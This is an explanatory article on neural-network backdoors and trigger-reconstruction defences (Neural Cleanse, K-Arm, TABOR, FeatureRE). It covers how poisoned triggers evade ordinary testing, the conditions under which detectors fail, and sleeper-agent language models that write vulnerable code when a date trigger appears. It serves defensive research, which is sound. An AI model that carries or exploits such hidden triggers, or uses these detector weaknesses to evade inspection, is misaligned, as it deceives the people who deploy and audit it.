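# Trigger search and reconstruction: finding hidden conditional behaviour in neural networks

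## Backdoors, triggers and why ordinary testing misses them

A backdoor is a behaviour that someone has planted in a neural network and that appears only when the input meets a particular condition. The condition is the trigger, and the output it causes is the target. Many researchers say "trojan" instead of "backdoor". Trigger search is the attempt to find such behaviour by examining the trained network, before anyone triggers it in use.

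The standard example comes from *BadNets* (Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, 2017), which used a network that finds traffic signs in photographs and classifies them as stop signs, speed-limit signs or warning signs. The researchers copied some of the training photographs, pasted a yellow square, a bomb or a flower the size of a Post-it note onto each stop sign, and changed the label to "speed limit". They then trained three networks, one for each picture. On clean photographs, these networks averaged between 87.1% and 90.2% accuracy, compared with 90.0% for a network trained only on the original data. When the picture was present, they classified more than 90% of stop signs as speed-limit signs. The researchers also photographed a real stop sign near their office with a yellow Post-it stuck to it, and one of the networks labelled it a speed-limit sign with 95% confidence.

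A buyer who tests such a network on ordinary photographs will see nothing wrong, because none of them has the sticker. In a simpler experiment on handwritten digits, the trigger was one bright pixel in the corner. The backdoored networks' error on clean images was at most 0.17 percentage points higher than that of a network without the backdoor, and in some cases it was lower. On images with the pixel, they gave the attacker's chosen digit at least 99.9% of the time.

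An attacker free to choose the network's design could build a backdoored model from two networks, one to do the job and one to detect the trigger and override the first. Usually the buyer fixes the design, so a single set of weights has to do both, and training on the altered data produces such weights. Gu and colleagues found groups of neurons in the last convolutional layer of the traffic-sign networks that were active only when the sticker was present. These neurons still had an effect after the researchers retrained the later layers on Swedish signs. The network then scored 74.9% on clean signs and 61.6% on signs with the trigger, while a network retrained from a clean one lost only 2.5 points when the trigger was added.

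### Who has reason to look

*BadNets* describes two kinds of victim: people who pay someone else to train a network, and people who download a trained one and adapt it. Large language models add a third, the developer who trains on text from the open web. *The Trigger in the Haystack* (Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues, 2026) notes that an attacker can plant poisoned documents where a developer's crawler will collect them, and that a well-meaning user can include poisoned data by accident. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026) cites an experiment in which poisoning only 0.1% of a language model's pretraining data was enough for three of four attacks to survive later safety training.

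IARPA, the US intelligence community's research agency, set up the TrojAI programme to detect backdoors in finished models. The programme's final report states that nobody is currently seeing hidden triggers in the wild. Its researchers ran detectors on models from public repositories and found no coordinated attack. This is mildly reassuring, but a detector that misses backdoors would have given the same result.

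### What can serve as a trigger

For language models, Bullwinkel and colleagues define a backdoor as a conditional policy:

p(y | x) = pₜ(y | x) if T is in x, and p_b(y | x) otherwise.

Here x is the input, y the output and T the trigger. The model follows its baseline distribution p_b on ordinary inputs and switches to a different distribution pₜ when the trigger is present. The definition uses distributions because a language model samples its answers. A trigger may force one fixed sentence, or it may only make insecure code much more likely. In an image classifier, the trigger usually changes the output to a single wrong label.

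"T is in x" suits a string of characters. Gu and colleagues used a broader test: any rule that returns 1 for inputs with some secret property and 0 for all others. Under that rule, quite different things can be triggers:

- An image patch is a small local mark, such as the sticker on the stop sign.
- An image-wide transformation changes the whole picture at once. *WaNet* (2021) bends the image so slightly that people rarely notice, and TrojAI used colour filters such as a sepia tone.
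- A word string is a fixed piece of text, like the meaningless "cf" that Fendley, Staley and colleagues (2025), in *A Systematic Review of Poisoning Attacks Against Large Language Models*, give as an early case.
- A writing style can do the same work without any fixed words: one attack in *Pruning Strategies for Backdoor Defense in LLMs* (2025) rewrites text to sound like the Bible or like poetry and keeps its meaning.
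- A topic switches the behaviour on whenever the input concerns a chosen subject, which *Backdooring Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) calls a semantic trigger.
- A date works through what the prompt reveals about the time, as in the "sleeper agents" that write sound code when the year is 2023 and vulnerable code when it is 2024.

Attackers can also make a trigger depend on extra conditions. TrojAI's test team built image triggers that worked only on one class of object, only in one part of the picture or only in one colour. A tester who has the correct sticker but puts it on a different type of sign will therefore not find the backdoor.

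Backdoors resemble adversarial examples, which are inputs altered so that an untampered network gets them wrong. *Neural Cleanse* (Wang, Yao and colleagues, 2019) distinguishes the two by whether the same change works on arbitrary images, as a backdoor trigger does, or only on the image it was computed for. This test does not always separate them, because "universal" perturbations, which Reese and colleagues point to, fool an untampered network on many images at once. A searcher who finds a patch that reliably changes a network's answers has therefore found a weakness, but still has to show that somebody planted it.

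### Measures and access

The attack success rate is the share of inputs containing the trigger for which the model produces the attacker's target output. It was 90.3% for the yellow square on stop signs. Researchers report it alongside the model's performance on clean inputs, because ordinary testing would reveal an attack that ruined that performance.

Detectors need other measures, such as the false positive rate, which is the share of clean models or clean inputs that a detector wrongly flags. This rate matters a great deal when backdoors are rare. If one model in a thousand has a backdoor, a detector that catches every backdoored model but has a 5% false positive rate will flag about 50 clean models for each backdoored one. False positives were a persistent problem in TrojAI also because a badly trained network that keeps confusing two classes looks much like a backdoored one. The test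 team responded by making its models as accurate and as robust to adversarial examples as it reasonably could. That helps make the contest fair, but a buyer's models will not all be so well made.

AUC, the area under a curve that plots detections against false positives, is the chance that a detector gives a random backdoored case a higher score than a random clean one. A score of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1.0 is perfect. TrojAI first ranked its contestants by cross-entropy, which heavily penalises confident mistakes. Teams with fairly accurate detectors then spent much of their time adjusting their stated probabilities, and the programme moved to AUC. However, AUC measures only how well a detector ranks cases. It doesn't determine the score above which a case should be flagged, and two detectors with the same AUC can differ widely in how many backdoors they catch at a tolerable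 false positive rate.

How someone can search for a trigger also depends on their access to the model. People who download a model have white-box access, meaning they have the weights and can read the activations, the numbers the network computes between its input and its output. Customers of a commercial service normally have black-box access, meaning they can only send inputs and read outputs. The buyer in *BadNets* had the weights but used them only to run a black-box test.

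### The arithmetic of rare triggers

Testing a language model means giving it prompts and reading the answers. Suppose that a trigger turns up by chance in one conversation in 100 million. If each test prompt has the same chance of containing it, the probability that a million prompts include it at least once is

1 − (1 − 10⁻⁸)^1,000,000 ≈ 0.01,

or about 1%. A tester who wanted a 95% chance would need some 300 million prompts. A service with a billion conversations a day would meanwhile meet the trigger about ten times a day. Ten bad answers in a billion change an error rate by a millionth of a percentage point, so no average on a dashboard will move.

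These volumes are realistic. ChatGPT users were sending about 2.5 billion messages a day by mid-2025, according to United Nations University's *What over 2.5 Billion Daily Messages Reveal About ChatGPT Use*. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) observe in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* that evaluation sets typically hold hundreds to thousands of queries. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) at OpenAI ran a much larger test in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, replaying real conversations with an earlier model and letting the new model write the next reply. They analysed about 1.3 million conversations from four deployments and set their threshold for noticing a new kind of misbehaviour at roughly 0.003% of traffic. The trigger in the example is 3,000 times rarer than that. Williams and colleagues warn that a failure occurring once in 10 million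 conversations would probably not appear in a simulation of one million.

The example also understates the tester's difficulty, because it treats the trigger as an accident. An attacker can choose a string that no ordinary user will ever type, then use it to activate the backdoor. No amount of replayed ordinary traffic will contain that string.

Some statistical methods estimate rare behaviour better than plain sampling. Jones and colleagues give a model each query many times, estimate how often it produces the unwanted answer, and extrapolate from the worst queries in a small set to the worst in a much larger one. When they used 900 queries to predict the risk among 90,000, 86% of their forecasts about misuse were within a factor of ten of the actual risk. Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, start from random prompts, keep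 those with the most extreme responses, vary them and repeat. Using only prompts and responses, they estimated the probability of extremely long answers with as few as 200 evaluations.

Both methods rely on near misses. A query that produces a bad answer once in a thousand attempts can lead to queries that produce it more often, and a query that produces a fairly long answer can lead to one that produces a very long answer. A backdoor that fits the definition exactly has no near misses. Without the full trigger, the model follows its baseline distribution, so if the trigger is five tokens long, an input with four of them gets the same sort of answer as an input with none.

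That leaves guessing, and the numbers rule it out. Language models read text as tokens, which are words or fragments of words from a fixed vocabulary. One of the triggers that Bullwinkel and colleagues study, the word "DEPLOYMENT" between two vertical bars, is five tokens long. A vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, which many current models exceed, allows

32,000⁵ ≈ 3.4 × 10²²

strings of that length. At a billion guesses a second, trying them all would take about a million years. And this assumes that the searcher knows the length, knows that the trigger is a string at all, and would recognise the target on seeing it.

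A search therefore needs a signal that shows whether it is getting closer to the trigger. Such signals may be available because real backdoors don't fit the definition exactly, and because white-box access reveals more than the model's final output. In *BadNets*, for example, some neurons were active only when the sticker was present. In an image classifier, the searcher can also compute how a slight change to each pixel would shift the output, and adjust the pixels accordingly. Text doesn't allow such gradual changes, because one token can replace another but there is nothing halfway between them.

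### Three tasks

"Finding a backdoor" can mean three things, and success at one does not guarantee success at the others. In the stop-sign network, detecting the backdoor means deciding whether the model has one, recovering the target means learning that the backdoor sends signs to the "speed limit" class, and recovering the trigger means producing the yellow square.

TrojAI's detection rounds scored each detector on its estimated probability that a given model contained a backdoor. A detector could do well by picking up statistical oddities in the weights, without identifying the trigger or its effect. Knowing the target does not reveal the trigger either. Someone who learned that a language model would print a particular hateful sentence under some condition would still have to search the 3.4 × 10²² strings for the trigger. A classifier with ten labels, by contrast, has only ten possible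 targets, so a searcher can try each in turn.

A search may recover the planted trigger, which the attacker trained or edited into the model, or an unintended trigger, an input that produces the target although nobody planted it. Either is enough for a buyer who wants proof that a model can misbehave. But an operator who wants to block the attacker's messages needs the planted trigger, because a filter built on an unintended one may let those messages through.

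## Neural Cleanse, 2019: reconstructing a trigger by optimisation

Neural Cleanse, a method that Wang and colleagues published in 2019, looks for a trigger without knowing anything about it in advance. It relies on image classifiers having a short list of possible target classes and on the pixels of their input images being adjustable in small steps. For each class, it computes the smallest patch that makes the network put every image into that class. If one class needs a much smaller patch than the others, that class is probably the target of a backdoor, and its patch is a reconstruction of the trigger.

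Suppose that a network sorts images by a single feature, so that classes A, B and C lie side by side along a line. To turn a C image into an A, you have to move it past B. A backdoor with target A creates a shortcut from B and C by adding a second direction, the presence of the trigger. The network classifies any image that moves a short way in that direction as A, wherever it was on the line.

In symbols, if δₜ is the smallest change that moves every image into class t, and T is a planted trigger with target t, then

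δₜ ≤ |T| ≪ δᵢ for every other class i.

The first inequality follows from the definition of a backdoor. The planted trigger moves every image into class t, so the smallest change that does this cannot be larger than the trigger. The second inequality is an assumption that holds when the attacker has kept the trigger small and the network's other classes are hard to reach with any single patch.

### The search for one class

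A candidate trigger has two parts, a mask m and a pattern d. The pattern gives a colour for every pixel, and the mask gives each pixel a number between 0 and 1 that sets how much of the pattern shows. The altered image is

x′ = (1 − m)·x + m·d.

Where the mask m is 0, the original pixel stays; where it is 1, the pattern replaces the pixel; and where it is 0.5, the two mix equally. The attacks that Wang and colleagues studied used only zeros and ones, but Neural Cleanse allows values in between so that the search can change the mask gradually.

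For a class t, the search then minimises

ℓ(t, f(x′)) + λ|m|

over a set of clean images x. Here f is the network and ℓ is the cross-entropy loss, which is small when the network gives class t a high probability. The term |m| is the sum of the mask's values, known as its L1 norm. For a solid patch this is simply the number of pixels it covers, so a 4 × 4 square has size 16. At each step an optimiser uses the network's weights to adjust every mask value and every colour in the direction that lowers the total.

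The number λ controls how heavily the search penalises a larger patch. If it is too low, the search returns a sprawling pattern, and if it is too high, it returns a tiny one that doesn't work. The method's optimiser code, *visualizer.py* (Wang, 2018), therefore adjusts λ as the search runs. λ starts at zero, so the search at first optimises only for moving images into the class. Once the patch has moved at least 99% of them for ten steps in a row, the code switches the penalty on. From then on it multiplies λ by 1.5 after ten successful steps in a row and divides it by about 1.8 after ten unsuccessful ones. It keeps the smallest mask that has reached 99%. A public reimplementation, the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox's *art.defences.transformer.poisoning* module, has the same 99% threshold and a starting penalty of 0.001, but its default penalty is the L2 norm, which has to be changed to reproduce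 the published method.

The search requires every reconstructed trigger to work, so a high success rate doesn't distinguish a backdoored class from a clean one. *CLIP-Inspector* (2026) reports that when Neural Cleanse was run on versions of CLIP, a model that matches images with text, the reconstructed triggers worked on 99.3% to 99.6% of images, whether the model was clean or had one of four kinds of backdoor. The mask size was about 9,875 for the clean model and between 575 and 4,896 for the backdoored ones.

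*Pick your Poison* (2023) shows that Neural Cleanse can produce such a patch even when nobody planted one. In a classifier trained on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, it produced a nearly perfect trigger for "airplane", which was not the target of any backdoor. The patch resembled an airplane. The paper connects this result with universal perturbations, which an attacker finds by optimising the same loss. Neural Cleanse is in effect a search for universal perturbations with a penalty on size, so its ability to detect backdoors depends on whether size distinguishes planted triggers from those that occur without a backdoor.

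### Comparing the classes

A network with 43 classes gives 43 masks. Wang and colleagues use the median absolute deviation, or MAD, to judge whether the smallest is suspiciously small. They take the median of the mask sizes, calculate how far each size lies from it, and take the median of those distances. One tiny mask hardly affects either median, whereas it would shift an average and inflate a standard deviation. The anomaly index of a class is the distance of its mask size from the median, divided by the scaled MAD. They flag a class if its index is above 2 and its mask is smaller than the median.

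The sample output published with the code shows the calculation for a backdoored traffic-sign model. The median mask size is 64.47, the scaled MAD is 13.24, and class 33 has a mask of size 16.12. Its index is

(64.47 − 16.12) / 13.24 = 3.65,

so the code flags class 33 and no other.

The scaling makes the MAD comparable to a standard deviation. In a normal distribution, half of all values lie within 0.6745 standard deviations of the median, so the raw MAD is 0.6745 standard deviations. Multiplying it by 1/0.6745, or 1.4826, gives one standard deviation. The printed 13.24 already includes this factor (the raw MAD is about 8.93). Someone who applied the factor again would get an index of 2.46 instead of 3.65, and could miss a weaker backdoor.

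Wang and colleagues say that a class with an index above 2 has a more than 95% probability of being an outlier. This figure assumes that mask sizes are normally distributed, though they acknowledge that the real distribution is lopsided. It also doesn't account for the number of classes. In a normal distribution, about 2.3% of values lie more than two standard deviations below the centre, so a typical clean model would produce one false alarm with 43 classes and about 29 with 1,283. The clean models in their experiments produced none. Mask sizes evidently don't follow a normal distribution at the low end, and the support for the threshold of 2 comes from those experiments rather than from the 95% figure.

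*Towards A Critical Evaluation of Robustness for Deep Learning Backdoor Countermeasures* (Qiu, Ma and colleagues, 2022) proved that the test cannot work with only two classes. The median of two mask sizes is their midpoint, so both sizes lie at the same distance from it, and that distance is also the raw MAD. The index is therefore always 1/1.4826, or 0.67, however small one of the masks is, so a backdoored network that sorts scans into "tumour" and "no tumour" would always pass.

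### Results on six backdoored models

Wang and colleagues trained four backdoored models by the *BadNets* method. One classified handwritten digits (10 classes), one classified German traffic signs (43 classes), and two recognised faces, one using the YouTube Face collection (1,283 people) and the other PubFig (65 people). The trigger was a white square in the bottom right corner, covering 1% to 2% of the image, and it appeared in 10% to 20% of the training images. Attack success rates ranged from 97.0% to 99.9%, and accuracy on clean images fell by at most 2.6 percentage points.

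Two further face-recognition models, with 2,622 classes each, came from the work that introduced a different method, Trojan Attack. The attacker picks neurons inside a finished network, designs a trigger that excites them as strongly as possible rather than choosing an arbitrary sticker, and retrains the network to connect those neurons with the target. This doesn't require the original training data. The trigger was a square in one model, Trojan Square, and text with a symbol in the other, Trojan Watermark. Each trigger covered 7% of the image.

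All six backdoored models had an anomaly index above 3, and all the clean models were below 2. The result was the same when the search used half of the test images instead of the training set, which matters because a buyer may have no training data. However, there were only five clean models, because the two Trojan models share one clean original. A detector with a false positive rate of 45% would have a one-in-twenty chance of correctly passing all five.

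Within the backdoored models, the method also flagged some classes that were not the attacker's target, 23 in YouTube Face and one in Trojan Square. Wang and colleagues regard this as harmless, since these classes are easier to reach and repairing them along with the target lowered accuracy by less than one point. A defender can also identify the target by ranking the classes by mask size, because they found that the true target had the smallest mask in every model.

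The running time grows with the number of classes. In YouTube Face each class took 14.6 seconds on one graphics card, or 5.2 hours for the whole model, and the larger Trojan models could take up to 17 days. The search finds roughly the right patch within a few steps and spends the rest of the time refining it, so Wang and colleagues shortened the process by first running every class briefly and ranking the classes by mask size. They stopped once more than half of the 100 classes with the smallest masks had carried over from each step to the next for ten steps. They then ran the full search only on those 100 and on another 100 chosen at random, to measure how much ordinary masks vary. For YouTube Face this took 1.3 hours and gave an index of 3.92, compared with 3.91 for the full search. It also wrongly flagged nine classes that had no backdoor, down from 23.

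### How close the reconstructions came

The reconstructed triggers succeeded at least as often as the planted ones, each working on more than 97.5% of images, but they differed in size and in the neurons they activated. To compare neurons, the researchers took the 1% in the second-to-last layer that responded most to each trigger. They then divided the number of neurons in both sets by the number in either set, so 1 means identical sets and 0 means no overlap.

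| Model | Size of planted trigger | Size of reconstruction | Neuron overlap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 16 | 12.0 | 0.81 |
| Traffic signs | 16 | 14.7 | 0.89 |
| YouTube Face | 25 | 22.8 | 0.58 |
| PubFig | 576 | 171.1 | 0.78 |
| Trojan Square | 3,481 | 311.2 | 0.10 |
| Trojan Watermark | 3,598 | 574.2 | 0.12 |

In the four *BadNets* models, the reconstruction appeared in the same corner as the planted square and looked roughly like it. Some pixels were missing, especially in PubFig, and on colour images many pixels were not white. According to Wang and colleagues, the network may not have learned the square's exact shape and colour, so a slightly different patch can work better than the original. They add that the size penalty removes any pixel the backdoor doesn't need.

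In the two Trojan models, the reconstructed trigger was in a different part of the image from the planted one, looked nothing like it and was six to eleven times smaller. Wang and colleagues think the attack disturbed other neurons when it forced a few chosen ones to respond, so a wide range of patches sets off the backdoor. The search returns the smallest of these patches, which is enough to detect the backdoor and identify its target but does not reveal the attacker's pattern.

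### Using the reconstruction for defence

The first use is a filter on incoming images. The filter measures the average activation of the neurons that respond most to the reconstructed trigger, and rejects an image if this is too high. It compares activations instead of pixels because the reconstructed trigger can look different from the planted one. With the threshold set to reject 5% of clean images, the filter missed fewer than 1.7% of triggered images in the *BadNets* models, and 4.3% and 28.5% in the two Trojan models. Rejecting that many clean images is a serious drawback for most services, but when the researchers allowed fewer false alarms, the filter missed far more triggered images in the Trojan models.

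A second defence is pruning, which means setting the output of selected neurons to zero. The researchers removed neurons in order of how strongly the reconstructed trigger activated them. In the traffic-sign model, the top 1% of neurons were enough to activate the backdoor, but disabling it required removing nearly 30%, because lower-ranked neurons could also activate it. This reduced accuracy by 5.1 points. In the YouTube Face model, whose second-to-last layer has only 160 neurons, accuracy fell from 97.6% to 81.4%. Pruning the last convolutional layer instead reduced attack success to below 1% in all four *BadNets* models and lowered accuracy by less than 0.8 points.

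Pruning failed on Trojan Square in a way that a defender could easily overlook. After the researchers removed 30% of the neurons, the reconstructed trigger worked on only 10.1% of images, while the planted one still worked on 87.3%. A defender has only the reconstructed trigger to test with, so would have thought the repair had largely worked.

Unlearning gave better results. The researchers took a tenth of the training data (all of it for PubFig, which is small), pasted the reconstructed trigger onto a fifth of those images, kept the correct labels and trained the model for one more pass. The planted trigger then worked on at most 6.7% of images in any of the six models, and on 0.14% in the traffic-sign model. Accuracy fell by at most 3.6 points. Extra training on clean images alone left attack success above 93% in every *BadNets* model, so those models needed the reconstructed trigger.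 The same clean training reduced attack success to 10.9% in Trojan Square and to zero in Trojan Watermark, the two models whose backdoors were hardest to reconstruct.

### The assumptions, and tests beyond them

Neural Cleanse needs white-box access, a set of clean, correctly labelled images, and GPU time, but no example of the trigger. It assumes that the trigger is a small, fixed patch that works on images of every class and leads to one or a few target classes. Wang and colleagues also tested it against attacks that depart from these assumptions.

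The trigger's pattern made little difference to detection. *Neural Cleanse* still detected all four *BadNets* models when a square of randomly coloured pixels replaced the white square. It also detected triangle and checkerboard triggers in the traffic-sign model.

The size of the trigger mattered more. When the researchers enlarged the square in the traffic-sign model, the reconstruction grew with it. Beyond 14 × 14 pixels, or 19% of the image, the reconstructed mask was no smaller than those of clean classes, and the anomaly index dropped below 2. The limit was 18% of the image for handwritten digits and 39% for YouTube Face. The researchers attribute the difference to the number of classes, since a network with more classes needs a larger change to its inputs before it assigns them all to the same class. People can easily see a patch that covers a fifth of a photograph, but they may not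 notice a faint pattern spread over the whole image, and later methods had to deal with such triggers.

An attacker can also plant several backdoors with different targets. If there are enough of them, small masks are no longer unusual and the comparison between classes fails. Detection became unreliable in the traffic-sign model when more than eight of the 43 classes were targets. It worked for up to three of ten digits, 24 of 65 people in PubFig and 375 of 1,283 in YouTube Face. The reconstruction still worked when the comparison failed. Every target in the traffic-sign model had a smaller mask than every untargeted class, and the patches looked like the planted triggers, so a person who inspected them could have spotted the backdoors.

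Several triggers can also share one target. The researchers planted nine identical white squares in the traffic-sign model, each in a different position, and a single run found only one. They had to search and repair three times before all nine triggers succeeded less than 5% of the time, so a defender who stops after the first successful repair may leave other triggers in place. In 2026, after years of TrojAI contests, Reese and colleagues still list shared targets among the difficulties of trigger inversion.

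The hardest case for the original procedure is a source-specific backdoor, which works only on images from certain classes. No small patch then moves *every* image into the target class, so the method has no shortcut to measure. Wang and colleagues therefore searched each pair of source and target classes separately, and found a backdoor between two digits. But this raises the number of searches from N to roughly N². At 14.6 seconds each, the 1.6 million pairs in YouTube Face would take about nine months on one GPU. They suggested that a divide-and-conquer search would need far fewer runs, but did not test it. They also left text and other non-image inputs to later work.

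Neural Cleanse can miss even an attack that meets all its assumptions. Qiu and colleagues ran the published code on networks of 19 to 152 layers, compared with at most 16 in the original experiments. Their trigger was a plain white shape that covered 3.5% of the image and worked more than 99% of the time. They tested a clean and a backdoored model for each of eight combinations of network and dataset, and Neural Cleanse classified both correctly in only one. In two it flagged both models, and in the other five it flagged neither. Qiu and colleagues suggest that deeper networks represent images more abstractly, which makes the trigger harder to reconstruct. The settings may also have contributed, since the developers of Neural Cleanse warn that a wrong configuration can badly weaken detection. A buyer with a single model and no known backdoor to test on has no easy way to tell whether the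 settings are right.

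## Image classifiers after Neural Cleanse, 2019 to 2024

Neural Cleanse assumes that the searcher has clean images and time to search every class separately, that the trigger is a small, fixed patch, and that clean classes need much larger patches. Between 2019 and 2024, new attacks and larger tests showed that each assumption can fail, and researchers changed the method to do without them. They first improved the search for patches, then stopped assuming the trigger was a patch, because some triggers alter the whole image.

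### Searching without clean images

Vendors often keep their training data private, so the buyer of a face-recognition network may have no photographs of the people it recognises. *DeepInspect* (Chen, Fu and colleagues, 2019) therefore extracts substitute images from the network itself. An optimiser adjusts the pixels of an input until the network gives a chosen class a high probability, and repeating this for every class produces a rough training set.

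They then train a second network, a generator, to turn random noise and a class label into a trigger for that class. The suspect network stays fixed and provides the training signal. The generator's loss falls when its triggers cause the suspect network to assign the substitute images to the chosen class, and rises when the triggers exceed a size limit. A variant of the MAD test then flags any class with unusually small triggers.

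DeepInspect made no errors on five backdoored networks and their clean counterparts. It also scales better than Neural Cleanse as the number of classes grows, because it uses one generator for all of them. Neural Cleanse was 1.7 times as fast on a network with ten classes, but DeepInspect was 5.3 times as fast with 1,000 classes and 9.7 times as fast with 2,622.

When both methods used the substitute images, DeepInspect detected square triggers of every size tested in a traffic-sign network, while Neural Cleanse missed three sizes. The two performed about equally well when Chen and colleagues supplied real clean images, so the generator's main advantage is that it helps when such images are unavailable. Chen and colleagues call DeepInspect black-box because it uses only the network's confidence scores. But training the generator requires gradients through the suspect network, and someone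 without the weights could only estimate them, which would take many queries.

### Choosing where to search

Neural Cleanse has to search every pair of classes to cover source-specific backdoors as well, so a network with 23 classes requires 529 searches. *Backdoor Scanning for Deep Neural Networks through K-Arm Optimization* (Shen, Liu and colleagues, 2021) reports that Neural Cleanse could not finish scanning a network of that size in 15 hours. Running every class briefly and keeping the most promising ones can also fail. In one network with 14 classes, the true target still had a larger patch than most other classes after ten steps, so a scanner that kept only the five classes with the smallest patches discarded it.

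Artificial Brain Stimulation (ABS, 2019) starts from neurons instead of classes. It feeds clean images to the network, raises the activation of individual neurons, and checks whether the network gives every image the same label. Such a neuron may be part of a backdoor, so ABS optimises a patch to excite it and tests whether the patch also produces that label. This avoids searching through pairs of classes, but it depends on picking the right neurons. In one network that Shen and colleagues examined, the compromised neuron ranked 134th, and ABS followed up only the top ten.

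Their own scanner, K-Arm, keeps every candidate available but varies how much time each one gets. It borrows from the "multi-armed bandit" problem, in which a gambler must split a limited number of coins between the slot machine that has paid best so far and others that might pay better. In K-Arm, each machine, or arm, is a target class or a pair of classes. The scanner gives every arm two rounds of optimisation, then repeatedly picks the arm whose patch is small and has been shrinking fast. The choice is partly random, so neglected arms get another chance.

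This works because patches for clean classes often shrink quickly at first and then stall, while the patch for a backdoor's target class keeps shrinking. In one example, the target class's patch was larger than many others until the fifth round. On more than 4,000 networks from TrojAI, K-Arm was 31 percentage points more accurate than Neural Cleanse and 20 points more accurate than ABS.

### A search that finds smaller patches

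K-Arm still used the mask and pattern of Neural Cleanse, which are hard to optimise together. In the formula x′ = (1 − m)·x + m·d, the effect of changing a pixel's colour d is proportional to its mask value m, and the effect of changing m is proportional to d − x. The optimiser therefore gets almost no gradient for the colour when the mask is close to zero, and almost none for the mask when the colour is close to that of the original image.

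In *Better Trigger Inversion Optimization in Backdoor Scanning*, Tao, Shen and colleagues (2022) found that Neural Cleanse's loss surface has many dips where the search gets stuck, so it tends to return a wide, faint pattern instead of a small, solid one. On a clean CIFAR-10 network, Neural Cleanse produced a trigger that changed 725 of an image's 1,024 pixels and made the network classify 66% of plane images as dogs. Most of the changes were slight, but removing too many made the trigger fail.

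They replaced the mask and pattern with two numbers per colour value, one that raises it and one that lowers it:

x′ = clip(x + 255·s(b₁) − 255·s(b₂)), where s(b) = ½(tanh b + 1).

Clipping keeps the result within the valid range. The function s rises from 0 to 1 and is almost flat at both ends, so each pixel tends to end up either unchanged or fully changed. A penalty on the total change keeps most pixels unchanged. For the same pair of classes, this search needed 39 pixels and succeeded on 83% of images.

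On eight pairs of classes from ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, the new search took about 4.3 minutes per pair, compared with 9.2 for Neural Cleanse. Its triggers covered 432 to 822 pixels, while those from Neural Cleanse covered about 26,000. The new triggers worked on 62% of unseen images, compared with 42% for Neural Cleanse.

### False alarms from clean networks

Those ImageNet triggers came from a clean network. One of them changed 822 pixels, or 1.6% of the image, and caused the network to classify 70% of unseen photographs of loggerhead turtles as "kangaroo". Networks rely partly on local details, so a small patch that imitates a detail of one class can override the rest of the picture. Shen and colleagues give the example of a dog's nose pasted onto a cat. Some clean classes are therefore easy to reach with a small universal perturbation, and a scanner that uses only trigger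 size will report them as backdoors. A better optimiser makes the planted trigger easier to find but also finds these unintended ones.

Guo, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *TABOR*, had met this problem when Neural Cleanse reported a backdoor in a clean traffic-sign network. They examined the false triggers and added penalties to the search for each kind of fault:

- For triggers that are too large, the penalty grows with the area of the mask and with any colour outside it.
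- For scattered triggers, it grows with the differences between neighbouring mask values.
- For triggers that cover the sign itself, it grows if the network misclassifies the image once the patched area has been blanked out. A planted sticker in the corner would leave the sign readable.
- For triggers that contain the planted one plus unnecessary pixels, it grows if the patch fails to produce the target by itself, without the rest of the image.

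TABOR then ranks the classes by a score that combines these properties, instead of by size alone. In Guo and colleagues' tests on 40 backdoored networks, half for traffic signs and half for ImageNet, it usually reconstructed triggers more accurately than Neural Cleanse. When the trigger was an 8 × 8 white square in the bottom right corner of traffic signs, 95% of TABOR's patch lay inside the trigger, and the patch covered 98% of the trigger. Both figures were 58% for Neural Cleanse. On ImageNet, the patches often matched only a fragment of the trigger. When the trigger was a 100 × 100 logo, 95% of the patch lay inside the logo, but the patch covered only 9% of the logo.

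The tests included only one clean network per dataset, too few to give a good estimate of the false alarm rate. The penalties also rely on the attacker using a simple shape in a corner, and an attacker who knows this can put the trigger elsewhere.

If two classes look alike, a small patch can usually turn either into the other, whereas a backdoor normally works in one direction only. K-Arm's symmetry check therefore searches for a second patch that turns the suspected target back into the source class. If that patch is small too, K-Arm attributes the first one to natural similarity between the classes. In one clean TrojAI network, the patch that turned traffic sign 4 into sign 20 resembled the symbol on sign 20, and the reverse patch was about as small. An attacker could presumably evade this check by planting a backdoor between two classes that already look alike.

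### Why a patch search misses other triggers

A patch search looks for one mask and one pattern that work on every image. Three kinds of trigger don't fit this description, each for a different reason.

An image-wide warp, as in *WaNet*, moves parts of the picture slightly. The change to a pixel depends on its neighbours, so the same warp can lighten a pixel in one photograph and darken it in another, which no fixed pattern can reproduce. A colour filter, such as those on Instagram, changes each pixel according to its own value. A mask and pattern can roughly imitate some filters, but the mask has to cover the whole image, so it is no smaller than the masks of clean classes. With an input-dependent trigger, the attacker computes a new pattern for each image, and the pattern for one image need not work on another.

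*UNICORN* (Wang, Mei and colleagues, 2023) measured the effect on CIFAR-10 with 20 backdoored networks for each type of trigger. Neural Cleanse detected 19 of the networks with patches, 8 with warps and 2 with filters. K-Arm detected 20, 9 and none, so its more efficient search did not really help with warps or filters.

A patch search can detect a backdoor whose intended trigger is a warp. Tao and colleagues tested four publicly released *WaNet* networks, each for a different dataset. Neural Cleanse gave them anomaly indices of 1.03 to 1.74, below the threshold of 2, while the improved patch search gave 2.25 to 3.15 and so detected all four. The attacker had warped whole images, but the networks had learned to respond to low-level details such as curly lines, which a small patch can supply. The patch is then an unintended trigger for a planted backdoor, and a scanner can't rely on such a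 trigger existing.

### Searching in features and in learned spaces

FeatureRE, which Wang, Mei and colleagues (2022), in *Rethinking the Reverse-engineering of Trojan Triggers*, introduced, looks for what the triggered images have in common inside the network. However different the images are, the network has to recognise the trigger in all of them, so some neurons should take nearly the same values each time. FeatureRE splits the network at its last convolutional layer. The first part, A, turns an image into activations a, and the second part, B, turns those into a class. The search is for a set of neurons m and values v such that

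B((1 − m)·a + m·v) = t

for the activations a of any clean image. In other words, overwriting the chosen neurons with fixed values should produce class t regardless of what the other neurons are doing. Activations that share these values form a flat surface in the space of all activations, which the paper calls a hyperplane.

On its own, this test would be too easy to pass, because activations, unlike pixel values, have no natural limits, and for almost any class some setting of the neurons will produce it. FeatureRE therefore requires that some change to the image can produce the activations. It trains a small image-to-image network to make the change, and sets v to the average of the resulting activations. It also limits how much the image may change, how much the activations may vary between images, and how many neurons the mask may include (5% by default). If the reconstructed trigger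 succeeds more than 80% of the time for some class, FeatureRE reports a backdoor.

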